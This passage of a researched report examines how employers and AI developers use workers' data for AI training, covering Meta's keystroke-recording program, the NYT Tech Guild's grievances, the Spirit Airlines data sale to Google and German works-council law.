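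Le Monde, which made a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, reportedly pays its journalists 25% of the AI revenue that it treats as income from neighbouring rights. How the publisher classifies the revenue therefore matters as much as the percentage. Suppose a publisher with 500 journalists receives €4 million from a developer and applies the same rule. If it treats the full amount as neighbouring-rights income, the journalists share €1 million, or €2,000 each. If it attributes half of the fee to technical services or advertising, each journalist gets €1,000.

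It is also unclear whether the neighbouring right covers AI training. The right was designed for services such as Google News, which display extracts of articles. France's competition authority left the question open in 2024 when it fined Google €250 million, partly for using publishers' content to train its chatbot without telling them. If courts decide that the right doesn't cover training, French journalists could lose their legal claim to a share of training income, although a company agreement could still promise them a share.

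### Tools that measure and index Times staff

The Tech Guild's dispute is about data that the Times collects from its own employees. In May 2026 the union filed two grievances over a pair of internal tools. It also filed an unfair labor practice charge over the company's failure to provide information about its use of AI.

One tool, DX, measures engineers' output and their use of AI. Ben Harnett, a software engineer who chairs the unit's AI committee, says the Times introduced it to improve developers' experience and measure the company as a whole. He told Sato (2026), in *The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times*, that managers now quote individual figures in disciplinary meetings. A manager might tell an engineer that she made one "pull request" (a proposed set of changes to a program's code) in a week, and that this was 25% below the industry standard.

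The number can be badly misleading, because an engineer who spends the week tracing a fault that crashes the app may submit one short change, while a colleague who corrects spelling on five pages submits five. Harnett argues that the benchmark has become "a de facto quota". An employer has a legitimate interest in knowing whether its engineers are productive and whether costly AI tools help them. Aggregate figures may be good enough for that, but they are poor evidence against a particular employee.

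The other tool, Glean, indexes internal wikis, code documents, Google Docs and emails so that staff can ask questions about them. An engineer can use it to find an old design document, but a manager could also ask it what she had contributed lately, and Glean might draw on her unfinished drafts and comments. The union suspects from the style and format of recent disciplinary notices that managers have used Glean to write them. Harnett also says that the tool sometimes generates falsehoods, which would be a serious problem in a disciplinary case.

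Glean can do all this without training a model on the engineer's documents, so a contract that banned only "training" on staff records would not restrict it. The Tech Guild relies instead on the terms in its contract that cover privacy and monitoring, job descriptions, notice and bargaining.

The Tech Guild's AI clause is weaker. The guild won its contract after an eight-day strike, and the clause creates a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence", which must meet twice a year if the union asks. Management offered the Times Guild the same language. The union can raise complaints about DX in the committee, but the published description doesn't suggest that the committee can stop the company from using the tool.

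Danielle Rhoades Ha, a Times spokesperson, said the company disagreed with how the grievances characterized its conduct and would answer them through the normal contractual process. She said it would respond to the request for information "in due course", as it had to more than 80 others in recent years. The Times did not answer Sato's specific questions about how it uses the two tools. No ruling on the grievances or the charge appears to be public.

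The information request may be the most useful part of the case. If the Times has to disclose which records the tools collect, who can search them and whether any vendor may reuse them, the union will know whether it has a dispute over AI training as well as monitoring.

### Notice at Microsoft

Union contracts at Microsoft contain a notice clause closer to Politico's. According to CWA, the company must notify the union when it introduces AI that affects the work of employees in the bargaining unit. Axios reports that the clause is stronger at ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, where management must notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools. The ZeniMax contract also requires that AI support workers and not replace them.

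As with effects bargaining, timing is a problem because these terms apply only once AI changes someone's work. Suppose a game studio trains a model on its testers' old bug reports to find faults in new games. Microsoft could reasonably argue that no duty arises until the studio decides to use the model, and that bargaining over every experiment would be pointless when many are never put into use.

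The union could still negotiate over the tool at that stage, and in a grievance it could cite the promise that AI will support workers. But Microsoft can cut jobs for reasons unrelated to a new tool. The CWA is now contesting the layoffs of more than 400 union members, and the AI clause would help them only if the union could connect the layoffs to AI.

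## Meta: recording employees' keystrokes and screens

Meta's US office staff had no union contract when the company began recording their keystrokes and screens in April 2026 to train AI agents, so they couldn't invoke a notice clause like Microsoft's. They protested with flyers, internal posts and a petition, and about six weeks after announcing the program, Meta let them pause the recording for short periods. On June 22 it suspended the program after an engineer found that anyone in the company could open the collected data. Meta hasn't said the program is over.

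### What Meta recorded and why

The program, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), began inside Meta's AI unit earlier in the year, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Software on work computers captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. According to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers*, it ran only on designated work applications and websites, and Meta did not make the list public.

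In a memo quoted by Paul and Horwitz (2026), Meta told staff that its models still struggled with dropdown menus, keyboard shortcuts and the like, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance, and that safeguards protected sensitive content.

Meta's case for recording real work is reasonable up to a point. As the refund example shows, recordings supply the screens and clicks that imitation learning needs and manuals lack. Meta could have hired contractors to make recordings, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, preferred employees. "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things," he told a company meeting, in leaked audio quoted by WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. He added that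 Meta's staff were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire.

That reason doesn't fit the memo well, because demonstrating a dropdown menu doesn't take unusual intelligence. It makes more sense if Meta also wanted its models to learn how skilled people decide what to do, as many employees feared. Platformer reported that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

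### How far the recording reached

In late May, Reuters obtained internal documents showing that MCI collected data from more than 200 applications and websites. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, also describes complaints from people working at home that the tool used up a month's internet allowance within days.

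Dave Arnold, another spokesperson, said that MCI focused on how people interact with computers and not on what their screens contained. That distinction is hard to maintain. A recorded click is of little use for training a model without a record of what the person clicked on, and a screenshot of an inbox includes the emails whether or not Meta wants them.

One employee examined MCI's log files with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses and anything employees copied and pasted. She said MCI then stored this material unencrypted. She argued that such detailed records could teach an agent which document to use and what to do next, as well as how to click. Other employees replicated the analysis. Arnold called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but wouldn't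 answer questions about specific claims. Her post later disappeared, and he wouldn't say whether Meta had removed it. Log files are good evidence of what a tool captured, but they can't establish what Meta planned to do with it.

Meta installed MCI only on US employees' computers. It doesn't seem to have publicly explained why, but Platformer attributes the limit to European privacy laws and worker protections, and The Next Web points out that EU and UK law might require explicit consent.

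The limit did not keep European data out. If an engineer in Dublin wrote to a colleague in California about a sick child, the recorder on the Californian's computer could capture the message. Meta acknowledged this in answers for staff, while telling the Irish privacy regulator that EU employee data fell outside the tool's "primary purpose".

Meta also told employees that it would separate the data from their identities and therefore couldn't look up or delete one person's records. So an employee who won an exemption in June couldn't have her recordings from April deleted.

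### The employees' objections

Employees worried that MCI would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some asked about Gmail, which was on the approved list, and Bosworth replied that it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer. His advice is sensible but doesn't help with private matters that belong on a work computer, such as a message to a manager about medical leave.

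Bosworth had ruled out an opt-out on work laptops, so employees who objected had to accept the recording or leave. Meta was also about to lay off roughly 8,000 of its 78,865 staff in May, according to The Next Web (2026), and it decided not to fill another 6,000 open positions.

A few weeks of recordings are very unlikely to have produced an agent that could replace those 8,000 people. Meta presented the cuts as an efficiency measure while it prepared to spend up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Employees had better reason to worry about later rounds of layoffs. In August, Meta was reported to have dropped a further restructuring plan that would have laid off thousands. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) attributes this to AI that wasn't good enough. If that is right, those employees kept their jobs because Meta's agents were too weak,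 and staff had a good reason not to help improve the agents.

### Flyers, a petition and a union drive

*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that employees put up flyers in at least five US offices on May 12. They left them in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers. The flyers asked colleagues whether they wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and directed them to a petition against MCI, according to The Jerusalem Post. Both the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who protest together, even if they have no union.

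More than 1,600 employees had signed by June, and the count later passed 1,800. That was about 2% of the workforce before the layoffs, but that workforce included many people outside the United States whose computers Meta wasn't recording.

US staff could normally oblige Meta to bargain only if 30% of a proposed bargaining unit asked for an election and a majority of those voting then chose a union. The unit could be as small as the engineers at one office. No US election petition or unfair labor practice charge over MCI appears to be public.

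The clearest union drive is in Britain, where Meta did not install the tool. One London employee changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began recruiting colleagues with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. The employee told Bansal that 500 sign-ups would be enough for recognition. A recognized British union could ask Meta which of its members' messages MCI had captured, but it could not negotiate for an engineer in California.

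### From a 30-minute pause to a suspension

Meta made its first concessions on June 2. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its Superintelligence Labs, announced that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. He said Meta remained confident in its privacy protections but had heard employees' concerns, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026).

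Pausing the recorder helps when an employee knows something private is coming. She can pause it before she opens a tax form, but not before a colleague unexpectedly messages her about his divorce. The colleague has no control over her recorder. An exemption would stop the recording on her computer, but she had to request one, and Meta decided whether to grant it.

Bosworth later gave a different reason for the concessions. In an interview released in July, he said that Meta was collecting too many similar examples when its models needed variety, so it had let people who objected take an "infinite pause", according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. This is hard to reconcile with Kasriel's memo, which cited employees' concerns and set a 30-minute limit.

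Still, the variety of the recordings affects employees' bargaining power. A model learns little more from a hundred engineers opening the same menu than from one, so Meta loses almost nothing if a few of them opt out. Someone with an unusual job may have more leverage, but would also be easier to identify in the recordings.

On June 22, an engineer warned in an internal security notice that anyone inside Meta could access employee data across 45,000 database tables. The tables included private conversations, full AI prompts, transcriptions and "people and performance data", according to WIRED. The presence of performance data doesn't prove that Meta had used MCI to assess anyone. But a promise not to use recordings in performance reviews protects employees much less if any manager can open them.

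The petition had warned Meta about "the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure". Bosworth admitted that the program had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review, and later said that a researcher had put processed data in the wrong place. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. In the internal discussion, one employee who had opened tax and medical records on a work computer asked for a deeper investigation, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026).

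Meta announced the suspension the same day but needed time to switch MCI off on every computer, and the tool was still recording that afternoon.

Employee protest was probably one reason Meta suspended the program, but not the only one. Meta had kept recording for almost three weeks after its June concessions, despite the petition, and stopped within a day of the security notice. However, WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that many critical comments appeared on internal forums before Meta acted. If employees had accepted the program from the start, Meta might have corrected the access settings and kept recording.

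Futurism reported in June that Meta was ready to resume the tracking once it had resolved the problem. Business Standard reported that the tracking had still not resumed two months after the suspension, and no later restart appears to be public. Meta says the program is suspended, not cancelled, and has indicated that participation would be optional if MCI returned.

### What the protest could not secure

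Meta's employees won some control over the recorder in six weeks, much faster than Politico's journalists got their ruling. But Meta's employees have only a promise from the company, not a contract they can enforce as the journalists had.

Suppose Meta brings MCI back next spring with an on-off switch. The company could set the switch to "on" by default, let managers see who turned it off, or remove it a year later. A collective agreement could prohibit all three, and an employee whose manager punished her for opting out could file a grievance. Without an agreement, the National Labor Relations Act probably wouldn't protect her if she quietly turned off the recorder for her privacy.

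Employees also can't find out how Meta used the recordings or whether it trained a model on any of them, because Meta hasn't said. A union with bargaining rights could demand relevant information, but petitioners can only ask for it. If Meta announced that it had deleted all the recordings, no outside party could check, and any model already trained on them could retain what it had learned.

Meta has its own reasons to be careful, because another leak would be embarrassing and skilled engineers can take jobs elsewhere. Bosworth told an internal meeting that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been". But the risk of losing engineers is lowest when the whole industry is cutting jobs, which is also when employees worry most about training their replacements.

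### Other employers

OpenAI has reportedly obtained workplace data through paid contractors instead of recording its own staff. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, OpenAI was asking contractors in January 2026, through the data company Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. The contractors were told to remove confidential material first.

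A contractor can choose which files to upload, so she has more control than a Meta employee had in April. But a spreadsheet from an old job may belong to her former employer and contain work by colleagues who know nothing about the upload. She also must decide what is confidential, even though she has an interest in submitting the file.

At Oracle, more than 600 laid-off employees signed a letter in April asking for higher severance and longer health coverage. They claim that the company used them to train AI systems and then fired them. Oracle did not respond to Bansal's request for comment, and the published claim doesn't specify what data the company used, so the evidence is much weaker than at Meta. Oracle told the workers that it would accept only individual letters. They sent those too, without result. They had already lost their jobs and could not withhold work, whereas Meta's staff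 could protest while the company still needed their recordings.

Many other employers with no AI project already monitor their staff. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes products such as Hubstaff and Teramind, which track remote workers' applications and typing speed and take screenshots at random intervals. Occasional screenshots are a poorer record of a task than a full workflow trace, but they may still be useful for training AI. An employer could reuse them without installing anything new, so its staff might never see an announcement like the one that started the protest at Meta.

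## Spirit Airlines: selling a closed company's staff records to Google

Meta's employees could at least embarrass a company that still needed them. Spirit Airlines' staff lost that leverage in May 2026, when the airline closed and began selling its assets, including about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Google offered $10 million for these and other records, partly to train AI. Unions representing flight attendants and pilots objected in bankruptcy court. In November they got many personnel files removed from the sale and won an outside check on the de-identification of the rest. They did not win a veto, and no published term gives workers any of the money.

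### The archive and the auction

Spirit filed for bankruptcy in August 2025, for the second time in less than a year. It stopped flying on May 2, 2026, after a steep rise in fuel prices. About 17,000 people lost their jobs, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*.

The marketing news site PPC Land reviewed the asset list that Spirit filed in court. The emails came from 80,000 accounts and went back to 2018. The list also included 667,563 IT support tickets, about 30 million lines of computer code and more than five million crew pairings, which are the sequences of flights that a crew works. The personnel files covered 175,658 employees, some from as early as 1986, so most of those employees had left long before the airline closed. The files included 3.4 million payroll records and 148,018 tax forms.

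Spirit excluded 97.5 million customer profiles and nearly 31 million recorded calls from the sale, though it kept the right to sell its customer list to travel and hospitality companies. The sale would therefore have included the refund records a Spirit refund clerk worked on and her chats with colleagues about difficult cases, but not her calls with customers.

Spirit's files, like the archives of failed start-ups, appeal to AI developers partly because one event, such as a cancelled flight, leaves linked records in several systems. Google opened the bidding at $5 million. Mercor, the data company that tried to buy Warmly's records, countered with $5.2 million, then offered $7 million if it could take the raw files and remove identifying details itself. *Google's Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* (Willing, 2026) reports that Mercor later matched Google's $10 million bid on the same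 condition. But Spirit had stressed that an acceptable de-identification process might decide the auction regardless of price, and on August 14 it chose Google. Mercor became the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

Privacy had therefore affected the sale before any union objected. Mercor may have offered more for the raw files because it expected to keep more useful detail by processing them itself, or only because it expected to process them more cheaply.

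### The terms Google and Spirit agreed in August

The original agreement required Spirit to send its files to a contractor "acceptable to or designated by" Google. Google would pay the contractor and could comment on its methods. The contractor had to certify the result to Google's reasonable satisfaction before Google received anything.

The Next Web called this standard commercial drafting. A buyer that doesn't want personal data has a reason to choose a competent contractor, but Google also wanted records detailed enough to train on. The agreement gave no role to anyone whose only interest was the employees' privacy.

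The contractor had to meet the de-identification standard in the California Consumer Privacy Act, even for records that the act doesn't cover. Under that standard, nobody should reasonably be able to link the information to a particular consumer or use it to infer anything about that person. Health data had to meet the federal health-privacy standard.

Most of these protections referred to consumers, which became the union's main complaint. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA (AFA) objected that the deal's privacy design was "consumer-facing" but "its payload is disproportionately employee-facing". Google could have answered that the California act uses "consumer" for any resident of the state, including employees, and that the agreement also excluded anything that applicable law treats as personal data. But most US privacy laws leave out workers, so a flight attendant in Florida would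 have had to rely on a generous reading of a California definition.

Google also promised to keep the data de-identified and not to intentionally link it to any person or household. It could pass the data to other companies if it bound them by contract to the same promise. The agreement did not limit the number of recipients or require Google to name them.

### How linked records can identify someone

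The clause that worried employees most required de-identification "while preserving referential integrity across the data set". In a database, referential integrity means that a reference in one file points to the right entry in another. For instance, the employee number on a support ticket matches the one in the crew schedule. A contractor can replace every name with a code and still preserve these links if each person keeps the same code throughout.

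Suppose the contractor replaces a flight attendant's name with the code P-48213. A former colleague who gets access to the files remembers that someone at the Detroit base took a long leave last spring and came back with a new surname.

| Record under P-48213 | What it shows | Flight attendants who fit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Crew schedule | Based in Detroit | 300 |
| Crew schedule | No flights for eleven weeks in spring | 8 |
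| IT support ticket | Asked in June to change the surname on her account | 1 |

None of the three records contains her name, but together they fit only one person. The code then leads to every message she sent on Teams, perhaps including one telling a friend that she had started treatment for depression. The AFA similarly warned that someone could still reconstruct information about "small identifiable groups", according to CWA, its parent union.

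If the worker labeled P-48213 had a different code in each system, the colleague couldn't combine her records this way. But Google would lose the links between a support ticket and the messages that resolved it, which account for much of the archive's value. One compromise would be to give each worker a new code for each task, which would link the steps of a task without linking everything she did over eight years. This would take more work, because someone would have to decide where each task begins and ends.

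The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell, quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that Google was resisting orders in the United States and Europe to share search data with rivals, in effect by arguing that true anonymisation is all but impossible. The cases differ because Google can promise to guard Spirit's records itself, whereas it can't guard search data once its rivals hold it. Even so, Chapell's comparison is a good reason to ask for more than Google's own approval of the contractor's work.

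### From the objection to the court's approval

Spirit filed notice of the auction result at 10 p.m. on a Friday, and objections were due at 4 p.m. the following Monday. AFA members and staff had found the auction plan earlier in August, in a notice that CWA describes as "buried" in the bankruptcy filings.

The union asked the court to exclude flight attendants' information from the sale and to bar the buyer from using it. It did not ask the court to stop the sale, and it said in its filing that it did not wish to prevent Spirit from "monetizing data assets" (Hong 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*, Fortune). Sara Nelson, the union's president, took a harder line in public, saying that "our data simply is not for sale".

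A Google spokesperson told Fortune that Google would receive no personal information from Spirit. In October, Google added that an independent third party would remove or de-identify this information before the data reached Google. These assurances were consistent with the August agreement only if the third party did this well enough, which was in dispute.

The court moved the hearing from August 19 to September 9 but did not approve the sale until November. Opposition grew in the meantime. On October 1, EPIC and the law professor Seema Patel filed a brief supporting the flight attendants. Led by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Steven Horsford, 121 members of Congress also criticised the sale.

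A court-appointed privacy ombudsman was more favourable. She found that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*, and she recommended approval. Her report did not assess the risks to employees, as EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* notes. US bankruptcy law provides for an ombudsman in some sales of personal information, but it defines that information as what people give a company when they obtain goods or services for personal use. This covers a passenger's address but not a flight attendant's disciplinary file.

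By mid-October Spirit had agreed to leave out medical, disability, and drug and alcohol testing records. On November 9, Spirit filed revised terms and the unions agreed to drop their objections. The AFA would drop its objection only if the court issued an order that substantially matched those terms.

Judge Sean Lane approved the sale from the bench on November 17. He found that the de-identification procedures complied with data protection law (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). EconoTimes reported the next day that the court had not yet entered the written order and that nobody had confirmed the data transfer.

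*Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) paraphrases Spirit as saying it was pleased to have settled with the unions while it "continued to maximize value for its creditors". Maximizing that value is a legal duty as well as a preference, because a bankrupt company has to raise what it can for the people it owes.

### What the unions changed

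The revised terms exclude several categories of personnel files. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026) lists medical files, drug and alcohol test results, performance reviews, payroll information, and grievance and arbitration filings. Smalley adds safety records, disciplinary records, and identification documents. EconoTimes reports that the terms also exclude material that a collective agreement protects as confidential.

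Google still gets most of what it wanted, including the emails, Teams chats and code. This weakens the exclusions somewhat, because although performance reviews are excluded from the sale, a supervisor may have discussed one in an email, and the de-identification process has to find that email among 100 million others.

The independent assessor is probably the most useful gain. The unions have a say in choosing the assessor, who must review the contractor's estimate of how easily someone could identify passengers or employees from the processed records. The contractor can't certify the data until that review is done, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. In the Detroit example, an assessor could ask how many flight attendants fit each combination of base, leave dates and support tickets, and press the contractor to blur the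 dates if a combination fit only one person.

| Term | August agreement | Revised terms in November |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel files | Payroll, tax, training and other employee records included | Medical, testing, disciplinary, performance, payroll and grievance records excluded |
| Emails and chats | Included after de-identification | Included after stricter de-identification |
| Check on the contractor's work | Google had to be reasonably satisfied | An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, also reviews the risk of identification |
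| Links between records | Preserved | Preserved among the remaining records |
| Identifying people | Google promised not to do so intentionally | Google may not knowingly identify people, try to identify them or profile employees |
| Security | No specific duty reported | Google must keep the data confidential and process it in a secure environment |
| Workers' right to refuse | None | None reported |
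| Payment to workers for their data | None | None reported |

Both versions keep the links between records, so the result depends heavily on the assessor. An assessor who can only review the contractor's work offers less protection than one who can reject it, and the published accounts don't explain what happens if the assessor thinks the risk is too high but the contractor disagrees.

The ban on identifying people is also limited to what Google does intentionally or knowingly. If a model trained on the archive repeated a recognisable story about a former pilot, Google could argue that it had not knowingly identified anyone.

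### Who can enforce Google's promises

The August agreement gave workers almost no way to hold Google to its promise. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), both lawyers at EPIC, argued in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that neither the union nor the employees could enforce it under contract law, and compared the arrangement to a "pinky promise".

The November terms should be stronger if the written order includes them, because a bankruptcy court can enforce its own orders and hold a company in contempt for disobeying them. The AFA took part in the case and made its withdrawal depend on protections for itself and its members, so it would have a good argument for asking the court to act. A former employee acting alone would have a harder time, especially if she didn't belong to a union.

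But the published descriptions don't identify who may bring a complaint, and they give no end date for Google's duties. The most natural reading is that they last as long as Google holds the data. Spirit is unlikely to enforce them, since it is winding down and will eventually have no staff or money.

Accounts of the oversight also differ. Vasile describes an independent monitor who will check how Google handles the data. Shepardson and Airways Magazine describe a review of the de-identified records and the risk assessment, which would mostly happen before Google receives anything. Airways Magazine worked from the court filings, so its narrower description seems more reliable. If it is right, there may be no outside oversight of how Google handles the data after the transfer.

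Later recipients are a bigger problem. The August agreement required Google to bind them by contract, and the promise not to identify people is still supposed to apply to anyone who receives the data, according to Arjun Bhatnagar, chief executive of the privacy company Cloaked. He told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or breaches a dataset like this one, "someone always finds an opening" to connect the records. "Always" is too strong, but the promise would be hard to enforce. If Google licensed the archive to a second company and that company passed it to a third, the third company would have made its promise to the second. If the third company then identified a flight attendant, the flight attendant would have no contract with it, and a court order directed at Google might not bind it.

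The reported terms do not limit the kind of AI system Google can build. In August, Google Cloud signed a five-year deal with Ryanair covering fleet operations and maintenance scheduling, according to The Next Web. There is no evidence that Google plans to use Spirit's records in that work. But if Google sold airlines a scheduling agent trained on those records, the privacy terms would not protect former Spirit schedulers from having to compete with it.

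### Why the unions had leverage in bankruptcy court

In late 2025, Spirit and the AFA negotiated changes to the flight attendants' 2023 contract under the Railway Labor Act (*Letter of Agreement*, 2025). Spirit was already bankrupt but still flying, so it needed flight attendants to work under the new terms. After May 2026, with the company closed, it needed nothing from them, and a strike would have put no pressure on it.

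The unions had leverage in the data sale because Spirit, as a bankrupt company, needed a judge's approval to sell major assets outside its normal business, and people with a stake in the case can object. Even an objection that fails can be useful, because delay adds to the seller's legal fees and gives the buyer time to reconsider. Google also had little reason to fight for payroll files after repeatedly saying it didn't want personal information. The unions were largely asking it to put that statement into an enforceable order.

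Payment would have been much harder to win. The $10 million comes to about $57 for each employee record, and any share for workers would have left less for Spirit's creditors, who could have objected. Many flight attendants were also creditors, because Spirit still owed them for vacation and sick leave, according to Nelson. Some of the sale money might eventually reach them that way, but it would repay a debt rather than pay them for their data.

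Nelson said in a statement quoted by Vasile that without the union "there would have been no one to speak for workers". EPIC and the members of Congress also spoke for them, but only after the AFA had started the dispute. An employee without a union would have had to notice the auction in the court filings, find a lawyer over a weekend and object by Monday afternoon.

The case is a weak legal precedent because the parties settled. Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* reported in October that experts thought the union's objection raised novel questions. The settlement left most of them unanswered, and the court did not have to decide whether workers have any right to stop the sale of their messages. The next union will have a list of terms to ask for, but a buyer could still refuse them and let the judge decide.

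Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji warned before the settlement that approving the sale over the unions' objections would encourage employers to collect as much data as possible in case they went bankrupt. That seems unlikely to be a strong motive, since few managers plan for bankruptcy and $10 million is very little money for an airline. Operating companies have a better reason to collect data, because they can license it or train their own models on it, usually without asking a judge. Failed start-ups can often sell their archives without going to bankruptcy court, so their employees may have no hearing at which to object.

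The AFA now plans to ask all the airlines that employ its members for contractual protection and to campaign for federal and state laws. A contractual ban on selling members' records would help while an airline is solvent, but a bankrupt company can ask the court for permission to abandon its collective agreement. A clause requiring the airline to delete messages after two years might protect flight attendants better, because Spirit could not have sold emails from 2018 if it had already deleted them.

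## Germany and the EU: works councils and data protection

Meta installed its recorder only on US computers, and German law helps explain why. A German employer generally can't install software that records its staff's screens until the works council agrees or a conciliation board sets the terms. Employees elect the works council to represent them in the running of the workplace. It is separate from a union and can't call a strike. EU data protection law also requires an employer to have a lawful ground for using records that identify people. Neither body of law gives workers a share of the money if their employer sells the records.

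### Approval for monitoring software

Co-determination is a works council's right to block a measure until it agrees or a conciliation board decides. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives councils this right when an employer introduces or uses equipment "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees".

According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the Federal Labour Court applies the section to any device suitable for monitoring, even though the word "designed" suggests that the employer's purpose matters. A German employer therefore couldn't avoid the rule by promising, as Meta did, to use the recordings only for training.

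In 2024 the court applied the rule to headsets in a retail chain's shops. Supervisors could listen in, although the system didn't record conversations and the headsets weren't assigned to particular employees. The council at one branch still lost its case because the system covered many branches, so the right belonged to a council higher up in the company, as SHRM's *Germany Headset System Monitoring Subject to Co-Determination* explains. The same would probably apply to a screen recorder used in several offices.

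Employers complain that almost any software can be used to monitor someone. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court refused to exempt even an attendance list in Excel from co-determination. The law firm Luther argues that some works councils have become obstructive and use co-determination "solely for the sake of co-determination". This criticism is fair when the dispute is over a spreadsheet, but much less so when it is over a program that records everything on a clerk's screen.

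### A screen recorder before the conciliation board

Suppose a German online shop with a works council wants to record 200 refund clerks for a year to train an AI refund agent. The shop must inform the council while it is still planning the project. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises companies to check early whether they need to involve the council, because its rights can significantly affect the timetable.

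The council will probably want technical help. It normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, but since 2021 section 80(3) has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council must assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays, but the two sides still have to agree on the expert and the fee, and a labour court decides if they can't. If the shop objects that a screen recorder isn't AI, which it might, the council could reply that it can't judge the recorder without understanding the agent it will train. An expert could warn the council, for example, that a ban on logging keystrokes achieves little if the screen recording continues.

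If negotiations fail, either side can go to the conciliation board. The employer and the council each appoint the same number of members and agree on a neutral chair, often a labour court judge. If they can't agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too, so the chair often decides.

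The board's decision replaces the missing agreement. Unlike a US employer in a deadlock, the German shop has to wait for the board, and it also has to pay for it. The board could reject the recorder altogether, but it must consider the shop's interests as well as the clerks', so it is more likely to impose conditions. The result might look like this:

| Issue | Shop's proposal | Council's demand | Possible decision |
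|---|---|---|---|
| Where the recorder runs | Every program, all day | Volunteers' computers only | The refund program only, with a pause button |
| Discipline and performance reviews | Allowed in serious cases | Banned | Banned |
| Storage | No limit | 30 days | 90 days |
| Sale to an outside developer | Allowed | Banned | Uncertain, because the board's power over a sale is doubtful |
| Payment to clerks | None | €500 each | None, because the board can't order it |

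The agreed or imposed terms form a works agreement, which applies directly to the clerks. A clerk can't waive her rights under it unless the council consents. Either side can normally end the agreement with three months' notice, but terms that the board had the power to impose stay in force until new ones replace them. Cancelling the agreement therefore wouldn't end the shop's ban on using recordings in discipline. If the shop started recording before reaching an agreement, the council could ask a labour court to stop it.

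### The limits of co-determination

Employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but nobody has to organise an election, and most small firms have no council. Public employees have staff councils under separate laws. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, notes that some observers were surprised that the federal staff council law has no AI provisions and want lawmakers to add them.

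Even where a council exists, its right under section 87(1) no. 6 concerns monitoring, not data ownership. If an employer exported five years of old support tickets and trained a model on them, it might not be introducing or using a monitoring device. The council would have a better case if an earlier works agreement on the ticket system had limited how the employer could use the tickets. Many German companies have such agreements for email and office software, so the council should check those first.

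The sale of a closed company's archive would be even harder to stop. When a workplace shuts down, German law keeps its works council in office to deal with the consequences, such as severance. Selling old emails doesn't obviously fall within that task, so a German council in the position of Spirit's unions would probably have to rely on data protection law.

The council also can't generally insist on payment for its consent. Its co-determination rights cover monitoring but not the price of data, and works agreements mostly can't regulate pay that union agreements normally cover. The shop might still offer a bonus to avoid months before the conciliation board. If the refund agent later led to mass layoffs, the council could usually force the shop to negotiate a social plan with severance pay, and a conciliation board could set the amount. Severance would probably be worth more to the clerks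 than a fee for their recordings.

A January 2024 case showed another limit on works councils' powers. A global maker of medical technology had let employees use ChatGPT voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had published guidelines for its use. Its works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an urgent order banning ChatGPT and similar tools and removing the guidelines from the company's intranet (Fingerle and Schubert 2024).

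The court refused. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees chose whether to use ChatGPT and reached it only through a browser. That reasoning is convincing on monitoring by the employer, which couldn't look into private accounts. But a clerk who pastes a customer's complaint into her own account may be giving workplace data to an AI developer, which can train on it if the account's settings allow. The council's right didn't cover that problem. The result might well be different if a company bought its own ChatGPT accounts and managers could read the logs.

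### Consent, purpose and legitimate interest

Clerks without a works council still have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The law covers the refund recordings as long as someone can connect them to a clerk or a customer. The shop needs a lawful ground to make the recordings, even if it removes names later.

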